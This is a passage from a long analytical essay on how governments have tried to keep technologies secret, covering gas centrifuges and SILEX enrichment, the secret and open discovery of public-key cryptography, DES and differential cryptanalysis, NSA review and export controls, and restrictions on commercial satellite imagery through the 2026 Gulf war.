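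The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute this argument, since the three physicists never had to cast, machine or assemble anything. But the argument supports only the claim that missing skill causes delay. Dennis calls it a "show slower", not a show stopper. Skills can also become easier to acquire. Dennis notes that copying DNA in a test tube once depended on a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

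### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge allowed enrichment in a much smaller plant that used far less electricity. According to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015), Washington first tried to deny the technology to another country in 1954, when Brazil wanted three low-capacity machines from a German firm. The Allied authorities who then governed West Germany refused permission, but Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation had ended.

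By February 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission thought that some 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant large enough to enrich uranium for several bombs a year. Its contractor Union Carbide estimated that producing weapons material would take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, about six and a half for a country such as Brazil, and about eight, with foreign help, for one such as Cuba.

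The commission's chairman, John McCone, wanted to classify the technology but had doubts. The Germans had already published much of their research, and the Soviet Union had the technology too, thanks partly to captured German scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, had since come home and taken the improvements to an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. McCone told a congressional committee that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". Officials hoped mainly to protect future improvements and unpublished practical know-how.

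The United States and its three European partners informally agreed in 1960 and 1961 to keep the centrifuge secret. Within weeks of the first talks, someone leaked them to a trade newsletter. A German diplomat complained that if this was classification, his government might be better off without it. In October the story reached the front page of *The New York Times*. The press coverage of the attempt at secrecy made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

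In late 1966 only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. But people in Europe also knew the secret, and in the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. He still needed equipment, which his network secretly bought abroad. The network later supplied Iran, whose centrifuge programme stayed largely hidden until 2002, according to the National Security Archive.

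R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks centrifuge technology would have spread without Khan. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Fourteen countries had done so with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says technology was a real barrier until the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing overtook the 1950s state of the art.

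Most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp thinks they were content to have the option and valued good relations with the United States and others more than a bomb. He concludes that governments should put more effort into reducing the threats that make states want nuclear weapons, and into getting leaders who seek them scorned instead of admired.

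In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins replies that American nuclear specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. He praises the research but doubts that one article will settle the matter. Kemp accepts that controls still hinder some states. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because their institutions could not run a research programme, and Kemp grants that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Khan offered Libya a complete bomb-making system, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

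Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the best argument he could offer for secrecy was that it causes delay, which gives diplomats time to act. He did not think the argument was crazy, but he found it hard to establish evidence for it.

Kemp makes a strong case that controls on centrifuges cannot stop a competent, determined state. Such a state can make the machine itself, so the one or four refusals discussed earlier would no longer be enough to stop it. His evidence is weaker on whether the controls delayed the spread of centrifuges. He studies countries that built them, which leaves out those that gave up before they started, and Pakistan needed a smuggling network even with the stolen designs.

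### SILEX and the reach of the law

The born-secret rule has an exception for new enrichment methods. Researchers may work on a method openly until it shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities of material, at which point it becomes secret. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone who had demonstrated a new method to report it.

On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that certain information about SILEX, a privately developed way of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. It was the first such decision under a 1998 regulation that requires the secretary or the deputy secretary to decide personally and in writing. The Federation of American Scientists first called the case unique, then published a correction. Officials recalled two earlier cases, one involving a similar laser method and the other involving fusion research by KMS Fusion in the early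 1970s. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission had asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges, and all four did.

The government had a better chance of containing these inventions than Morland's article. Morland had pieced together a decades-old secret, and others could do the same, whereas few people know a new process when the government issues a secrecy order. But an American order cannot stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same method.

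Wellerstein's larger complaint is that secrecy harms public life. He told D'Agostino that most Americans had no idea how large the nuclear stockpile grew during the Cold War, and that a handful of people still make decisions that affect hundreds of millions. After the Cold War, the government admitted that it had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests, and that researchers in the 1940s had exposed people to radiation without their informed consent. Hazel O'Leary, Energy Secretary from 1993 to 1997, released a full list of tests and the size of the stocks of weapons material, but her successors returned to older habits of secrecy.

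Wellerstein attributes this to caution rather than bad faith. An official deciding whether to release a single technical fact usually sees only a small benefit and a remote chance of disaster, so keeping it secret a little longer seems sensible. Decades of such decisions have produced a huge store of secrets, most of which he thinks are probably unimportant.

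## Cryptography: when the only inputs are mathematicians and computers

Cryptography has no equivalent of fissile material, and universities worldwide teach the mathematics it needs. Governments that wanted to keep strong ciphers from their rivals therefore had to control papers, patents and software.

### One discovery, made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a string of numbers used to scramble and unscramble them. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient makes two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key unscrambles it. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, the best-known system, the private key comes from two large prime numbers and the public key contains their product.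 A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a product hundreds of digits long.

James Ellis had the idea first, at the communications-security arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s, as Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, the armed forces were struggling to manage vast quantities of keys, and everyone thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret. He changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. The recipient would add noise to the line to drown out the speaker for an eavesdropper, then subtract it, since he knew what he had added. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the scrambling.

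Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and he had a proof within minutes. He imagined three enormous lookup tables that everyone, including an eavesdropper, could own. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The third table turns this entry and the recipient's original number into the message. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards. Nobody could write out such tables, so the proof showed only that the method was possible. Ellis wrote it up in a secret report in January 1970.

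He was weak in number theory and left the practical side to colleagues. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found a system that is essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line. Suppose they publicly choose the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the sixth power and sends the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 15. The other does the same with 7 and sends 11. The first then raises 11 to the sixth power, the second raises 15 to the seventh, and after dividing by 17 both get a remainder of 8. An eavesdropper sees 3, 17, 15 and 11 but not the 8. He could try every possibility with numbers this small, but not with very large ones.

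Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American academics, published the general idea in 1976 without knowing of the British work. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently reached a similar idea in 1974. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed RSA, which is named after their initials.

| Idea | Written up in secret | Published openly | Interval |
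|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A working system using two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

Williamson had thought of his method well before he wrote it up, so the last interval understates his lead. But Ellis says that GCHQ had not anticipated a system by Merkle and Hellman that relied on a different mathematical problem, though that system proved weak.

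GCHQ lost this secret without a leak, and secrecy may also have slowed its work. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to a working system, while the open researchers took ten months from Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Ellis could show the problem only to cleared colleagues, whereas any mathematician who read that paper could try to solve it. The comparison is rough, because nobody has recorded how much time either side spent on the problem.

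GCHQ kept quiet about its priority until December 1997, more than 20 years after the method became public. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reports that Ellis had died a few days earlier and that the first military device to use public keys dates only from the 1980s. By then GCHQ had lost its lead. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. It also reports a claim by Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), that his agency had also found public-key methods before the academics did. GCHQ did not release Ellis's two original papers until March 2016, when Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, posted the links to a cryptography mailing list.

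Ellis defended the secrecy. He wrote that most scientists want to be the first to publish, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it, so cryptographers reveal a secret only once keeping it has no further benefit.

### A secret that lasted

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the designers had built in a hidden weakness.

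In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, describes why IBM kept the reasoning behind the design secret. By 1974 IBM's team knew of a powerful code-breaking method, now called differential cryptanalysis, that nobody had published. After discussions with the NSA, the company decided that explaining the design would reveal the method and deprive the United States of an advantage over other countries.

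DES scrambles a block of text in 16 rounds under a key of 56 bits. Each round mixes some of the key into half of the block and passes the result through eight small lookup tables, known as S-boxes. An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because he doesn't know the key. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. The key alters both messages in the same way, so it cancels out:

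(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

Here *a* and *b* are matching pieces of the two messages, *k* is the key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. The S-boxes then change the difference, but some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two pairs for each. The attacker makes the target machine encrypt a great many pairs of chosen messages, looks for pairs that follow a likely chain of differences through the rounds, and deduces the key from them.

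IBM's designers required that no input difference produce the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. They also arranged the cipher so that any chain of differences had to pass through many S-boxes, which made each chain very unlikely. As a result, the best published attack of this kind needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, far more than anyone could realistically get a bank's machine to encrypt.

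Outsiders found differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on the method that year, and in 1989 Shamir showed its power against a shortened DES. Sean Murphy published a version in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers appeared. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. Shortly before that book went to the publishers, Coppersmith revealed that IBM had known of the method since 1974.

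Differential cryptanalysis had stayed secret for at least 14 years, roughly twice as long as Ellis's discovery of public-key cryptography. Few people were looking for either. In 1982 the open field consisted of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), a study for the National Academies. The field's small size helps to explain why differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for so long, but the same field found public-key cryptography quickly.

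The difference may lie in what the researchers had to work on. Any engineer could see that having to share keys was a nuisance. But researchers find code-breaking methods by trying to break ciphers, and the leading published cipher of the 1970s was DES, whose designers had strengthened it against this very attack. FEAL was weak enough for attempts to break it to succeed.

Chance could also explain it. If the open field had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding each secret, it would have had a 50 per cent chance of finding a given secret within about six and a half years, and a 23 per cent chance of still not having found it after 14. Two cases are too few to distinguish luck from the difficulty of the problem.

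The NSA probably gained something from those 14 years, because the attack worked on many ciphers other than DES, but it has not said which ones it broke. The secrecy also made the public suspicious of DES, which was stronger than it looked. Researchers worked out several of IBM's secret design rules by studying the published S-boxes, though that didn't lead them to the attack.

### The NSA and the open researchers

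The NSA both intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, and the growth of open research threatened both jobs. According to Wallerstein, the agency feared that publication could give foreign governments ciphers it could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, or help them attack American ones. The agency also kept machines in service for decades, often modifying them bit by bit, and fast publication of new theory would have shortened their lives. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing machines to last until 2030.

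These concerns were serious because a government that learns of a flaw in its code can't replace thousands of machines overnight, and an enemy may already have recorded years of messages. But businesses needed encryption too. A 1981 report for the Commerce Department, published by NTIA, its telecommunications agency, predicted that putting powerful encryption into hardware would cost almost nothing within five to ten years. Wallerstein notes that criminals or foreign agents could cause economic chaos by tampering with data, and that too much secrecy about cryptography might leave the country less able to stop them.

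In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, planned a symposium that included papers on the new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that presenting them might break the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, under which military cryptography counted as a munition. He worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The society went ahead, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

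Secrecy orders gave the NSA a more direct means of control. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee filed a patent application for an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he would face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no duration or justification for the order and no instructions for appealing. Carl Nicolai and two fellow engineers in Seattle received an order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases caused an outcry in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle one that October.

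The agency also tried to influence research through funding. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American university research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but kept the right to ignore unexplained objections. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss funding them himself. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the dispute made the front page of *The New York Times*. Landau compared it to the moments when physicists and biologists lost their freedom from government control.

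The foundation eventually funded both projects. Adleman's grant required him to hold back any result that might need classifying while officials reviewed it for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated milder ones. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

### The review scheme of 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group first considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because it expected more cooperation with a voluntary scheme.

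Under the scheme the group recommended, authors could send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to accept the result. Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could use directly in real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

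By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, which it settled with the authors. The scheme therefore put little burden on researchers, but its record shows little about how well it could protect a secret, because authors could choose not to send in a troublesome paper.

The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough, and expected the risk to grow as private companies drew more people into the field. It also disliked reviewing papers that were already with journals, because referees would have copies by the time it objected. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could copy the arrangement, since few fields are so small or have a government agency that understands the research so well. In December 2026, Grubbs (2026) argued in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that restrictions on using AI for cryptography, which the NSA had been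 discussing with AI companies, could give the agency the control over independent research that it had sought for half a century.

### Secrecy orders today

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law behind the Davida and Nicolai orders, is still in force. The Patent Office screens applications and refers sensitive ones to other agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). In peacetime, agencies must renew each order every year, but they can do so indefinitely. An inventor can petition the Patent Office and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, often without knowing the reason for the order.

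The list of subjects that prompt a referral is secret, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). The latest readable version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators. The law lets inventors claim compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real".

According to FAS, agencies imposed 356 new secrecy orders in the year to September 2024, up from 45 four years earlier. In a talk, *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) put the total in force for the 2025 fiscal year at 6,543, though he did not give a source. Most orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors. Of the 674 new orders in the five years to 2024, 76 (11 per cent) were imposed on private inventors, as Davida's and Nicolai's were. The NSA sponsored only two of the 674, though the armed forces may have requested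 others that cover encryption.

That is understandable, because a secrecy order reaches only people who apply for a patent, and academic cryptographers can simply publish. American patent law even lets inventors publish first and file within a year, and Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this loophole by protecting more disclosures made abroad. She thinks the orders on private inventors may also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but few people have challenged them in court. An invention may never be patented, even after its order is lifted. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released from secrecy in 2018 had since been patented, the Patent Office had no record of any.

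### Export limits in the 1990s

By the 1990s the government could no longer hope to keep strong encryption secret, so it tried to stop its export. American companies could sell ciphers of any strength at home, but they could generally get permission to export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so DES's 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, in France, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser in about eight days, mostly using idle computers.

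The limits did not stop people abroad from getting strong encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that used public keys to protect email, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal authorities investigated whether he had broken the export law, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules covered software but not printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

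In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach with the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt calls strongly while government agencies held copies of the keys. Its cipher was classified. Technology companies and security researchers opposed the plan, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access (Castro 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). The administration eventually abandoned the chip.

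Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The State Department said he needed an arms-export licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing. As in the *Progressive* case, no higher court settled whether the government may require permission to publish technical information.

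The new rules of January 2000 let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. By then the old limits had become hard to defend. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Foreign companies could also sell strong encryption, so the limits cost American firms sales without keeping it from buyers.

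The government couldn't stop researchers from publishing strong ciphers or foreigners from getting them, but it did weaken the products that most people abroad used by default. For much of the 1990s, someone in Paris or São Paulo who downloaded an ordinary American browser got encryption that an intelligence agency could break. A careful foreign ministry would have used something better, but many companies and individuals never checked. The advantage to the NSA may have been large, since much intelligence comes from people who take no precautions, but the agency has never published what it read.

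The policy weakened security long after it ended. Programmers had built the weak export ciphers into the software that secures websites, and many never took them out. In 2015, 15 years after the United States dropped the limits, researchers found that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using those ciphers on vulnerable websites, including the NSA's.

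## Satellite imaging: few satellites, then many

Anyone can learn from an optics textbook how a camera in space works. A government instead wants to hide recent pictures of particular places from an enemy, such as a picture of an airfield full of its own aircraft. Such a picture loses most of its military value within days, because aircraft, ships and troops move. Governments have therefore tried to control who owns satellites and how soon the owners release their pictures.

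### From two owners to many

The United States recovered its first photographs from orbit in 1960, and the Soviet Union followed in 1962. No other state could do the same for more than a decade. The US government did not admit until 1992 that the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran its spy satellites, existed. The Soviet Union could track the American satellites from the ground and flew its own, so this secrecy mainly hid the cameras' capabilities.

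Cost kept everyone else out. The width of a camera's mirror limits how much detail it can see from a given height:

*d* = 1.22 *λh* / *D*

Here *d* is the smallest distance between two points that the camera can tell apart, *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *h* is the height and *D* is the width of the mirror. From 600 kilometres up, a satellite needs a mirror about 37 centimetres wide to see one-metre detail, and about 1.2 metres wide to see 30-centimetre detail. A lower orbit allows a smaller mirror, but the thin air there drags the satellite down sooner. Townsend (2021), a US Army officer who advised the Joint Staff on space policy, writes in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* that the expense limited the technology to a handful of nations.

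Civilian satellites began with much coarser pictures. Landsat, an American programme that has surveyed the land since 1972, at first produced images with about 80-metre detail. SPOT, a French satellite launched in 1986, produced images for sale with 10-metre detail, enough to show runways and large buildings. In 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with one-metre detail.

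By 2014 the best commercial satellite, WorldView-3, could capture 30-centimetre detail, but it had cost nearly $600 million. It could photograph 680,000 square kilometres a day, roughly the area of Texas, so it would need about seven months to cover all the land on Earth. The California company Planet instead used many small, cheap satellites, an approach that became affordable as launch prices fell after 2015. In 2017 it began photographing nearly all the world's land every day, in 3- to 5-metre detail. By 2021, according to Townsend, at least 25 nations had imaging satellites of some kind.

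### An embargo, a licence and a purchase

When few suppliers sold satellite images, the United States could stop an enemy from buying them by persuading one or two of those suppliers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations, at American urging, banned the sale of satellite images to Iraq. SPOT, the only supplier apart from American companies, also stopped selling to the news media in case Iraq got the images second-hand. The American-led coalition then moved an army far to the west and surprised the Iraqis from the side. Townsend credits the embargo with making this possible, though Iraq had also lost its reconnaissance aircraft, which probably mattered too. He thinks a similar embargo would be far harder now that most major American allies, and China, have companies selling images.

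The United States relied on licences to control its own companies. A 1984 law let the Commerce Department license private satellites and suspend or end a licence without legal recourse for the owner. Congress removed that power in 1992, in the act that still governs the industry. Licensed companies must operate their satellites in a way that preserves national security. In 1994 President Clinton added shutter control, the power to stop companies from taking or distributing images when the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State judges that national security is at risk.

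No administration has formally used shutter control. Townsend expected news organisations to sue if one did, and satellite companies to start preferring other countries. But *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes an order to a satellite company as largely safe from a free-speech challenge, because the company is not a news publisher. No court has had to decide the question.

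In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time over the country on Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in high resolution. This limited access to the images without an order that anyone could challenge. The method depended on there being a single seller, and a second American satellite with even sharper cameras went into orbit the same year.

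### Limits tied to what others sell

American licences also limited how sharp an image companies could sell. For years, companies had to blur images with a resolution finer than half a metre before selling them to ordinary customers. The government relaxed the limit to a quarter of a metre in 2014.

The United States set a stricter limit for images of Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the 1997 defence authorisation act, allows American companies to sell such images only if they are no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources (Department of Commerce, 2020). For more than two decades the department kept the limit at 2 metres. A car covers about two pixels in a 2-metre image, too few to recognise it, but about 50 in a 0.4-metre image.

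The amendment limited American images to the level of detail available from foreign satellites, so it was bound to weaken as those satellites improved. The archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley date the change to 2012 in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, when foreign firms began to sell high-resolution images of the area. Hardly anyone noticed, and the 2-metre limit stayed for another eight years. In 2020 the department found that 0.4-metre images were readily available from foreign companies and changed the limit to match, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. An Israeli defence official warned of a possible security risk, Israel Hayom (2020) reported. By then an enemy could already buy such images abroad, and the old limit had mostly affected people who relied on free American services such as Google Earth.

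In May 2020 the government applied the same reasoning to the whole industry. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, issued the licences. Its new rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorts satellites by who else sells similar images. If a foreign company does, the American satellite goes into tier 1 and is exempt from shutter control. If only other American companies do, it goes into tier 2, and if nobody does, it goes into tier 3. The Space Review reported that the government saw little to gain by restricting what foreigners already sold. The rule is similar to the foreign-availability test that BIS uses for exports.

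The rule also ended most limits on resolution and stopped the government from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. Any shutter-control order must cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. The Secretary of Defense can overrule a finding that an image is available abroad, but Townsend expected this to be rare.

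Officials may also disagree about whether a picture does harm. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at al-Asad, an air base in Iraq that American troops used, and Planet released detailed images within hours. Iran could use the images to judge its aim, but they also showed the public that the damage was limited, which calmed fears of a wider war. Townsend counts the help to Iran as a risk to national security and the calming effect as a gain.

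### The 2026 war in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days, journalists used commercial images to report damage to American bases and to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this. Planet began to hold back its images on 6 March.

| Date | Supplier | Restriction |
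|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet | Four-day delay for the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 9–11 March | Planet | Delay extended to 14 days; all of Iran and nearby allied bases added |
| 4 April | Planet | Images taken since 9 March withheld indefinitely |
| Early July | Planet | About 250,000 withheld images restored |
| 13 July | European Union | 24-hour delay for two types of Copernicus satellite over the Gulf |

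Planet first described the delays as its own decision. In April it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict indefinitely, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. If Planet had kept to its 14-day schedule, customers already had the pictures taken up to about 21 March. Planet could remove those pictures from its website but not from its customers' files.

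Vantor, another large American supplier, also limited access but denied that the government had explicitly asked it to. It cited a policy it had followed for years. Three people in the industry told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to hold images back (*Nowhere to hide*, 2026).

American companies had good reason to agree, since the government is their largest customer. One of its contracts with Maxar, Vantor's predecessor, was worth $300 million a year, about 14 per cent of Townsend's figure for the industry's yearly revenue. By contrast, the fine for breaking a licence was at most $10,000.

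Because the companies agreed voluntarily, the 2020 rule did not require officials to keep the restrictions to the smallest area and shortest time possible, or to explain why they wanted to restrict images that foreign companies also sold. Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), published by a law-of-war institute at the US Military Academy, argues that governments should put such restrictions into licence conditions or formal orders instead of leaving them to companies' judgement.

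The United States then turned to its allies, asking the European Union on 26 May to delay releasing images from Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, which gives its images away. Seven weeks later, on 13 July, the EU agreed to hold back images of the Gulf from its Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites for 24 hours, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026). Townsend had warned that diplomacy would be too slow once fighting began.

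Planet's restored images show damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to the Russian-language news report *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). Customers had waited almost four months for the oldest images. The image reseller Apollo Mapping told its clients that by October the areas where companies would not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk significantly.

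Restrictions on satellite imagery had already lasted for much of the year when news reports in November and early December made it sound as if Washington had just imposed them. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) traces the story to an opinion piece that *The New York Times* published on 11 November. The piece, by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, describes the earlier restrictions and adds that they also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet had partly restored access by the time the article was prepared.

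### Who lost access to what

Kelevitch, who writes about satellite imaging, has argued that shutter control worked in the sense that the companies complied. It certainly kept pictures from the public, but it is much less clear whether it kept anything useful from Iran.

CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, though some officials and members of Congress suspected that it had. News organisations reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China, and that in 2024 it had acquired a satellite built and launched by a Chinese company. MizarVision, a Chinese firm that uses AI to analyse satellite pictures, published images of the American build-up a month before the war and continued after it began. In May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies.

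Iranian state-affiliated media also published high-resolution pictures of the damage to American bases. *The Washington Post* used them to report damage that the American government had not. *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a reprint in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the method. The reporters confirmed the locations of 128 Iranian images, then compared them with free images from Sentinel-2 and, where they could, with Planet's sharper ones. They verified 109 and excluded 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had altered any of the images.

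A separate search of Planet's images turned up ten more damaged structures. In all, the reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. The true number was probably higher, because where they had no high-resolution image, they counted only one structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several hits.

Sentinel-2 images were detailed enough to check whether a building in an Iranian picture had really burned, although they show no more detail than SPOT images did in 1986. A coarse image from a trusted source can confirm a sharp image from an enemy, so a government that wants to hide damage has to restrict both.

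The Iranian pictures were good evidence of what had been hit but weaker evidence of how well Iran could aim. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed them for the *Post*, saw no stray craters and called the attacks precise. But Iran chose which pictures to publish and had little reason to include its misses.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies who checked the *Post*'s analysis, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem". He doubted that withholding images indefinitely added anything, and suspected that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed. His argument is strong for moving targets. A warship travelling at 20 knots covers almost 900 kilometres in a day, so a four-day-old picture is nearly useless for finding it.

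It is less clear that two weeks is long enough for targets that don't move. A picture of a barracks or a fuel depot can guide a missile months later. Old pictures can also reveal habits. Satellite images suggest that Iran destroyed an American command aircraft in Saudi Arabia after its crew had repeatedly parked it in the same unprotected spot. An attacker can learn from a picture of a damaged base what still needs hitting, at least until someone repairs it. These are reasons for a longer delay, but they would have mattered more if Iran had lacked its own pictures. Most bases had also existed for years, so older images already showed their fixed buildings.

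Journalists and aid workers had fewer alternatives. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that outside checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while governments are still disputing what happened. Even a short delay uses up most of that period. Pictures released months later can still help historians and war-crimes investigators, because a picture remains useful as evidence long after it stops being useful for aiming a missile.

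Reporters could still buy images elsewhere. Airbus, the European aerospace company, kept selling them for a few hundred dollars each, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offered others. But a customer has to know where to look before ordering an image. Planet's daily record let people search for events that nobody had reported, or follow a ship over several weeks. Many companies sold single sharp images, but no other commercial supplier photographed the Earth as often, so the government could remove that record from public view by persuading one company.

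### Where the buyers went

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. If so, the restrictions cost American companies sales without stopping Iran from buying what it wanted. O'Connell did not give sales figures, and nobody has yet shown how many customers left for good.

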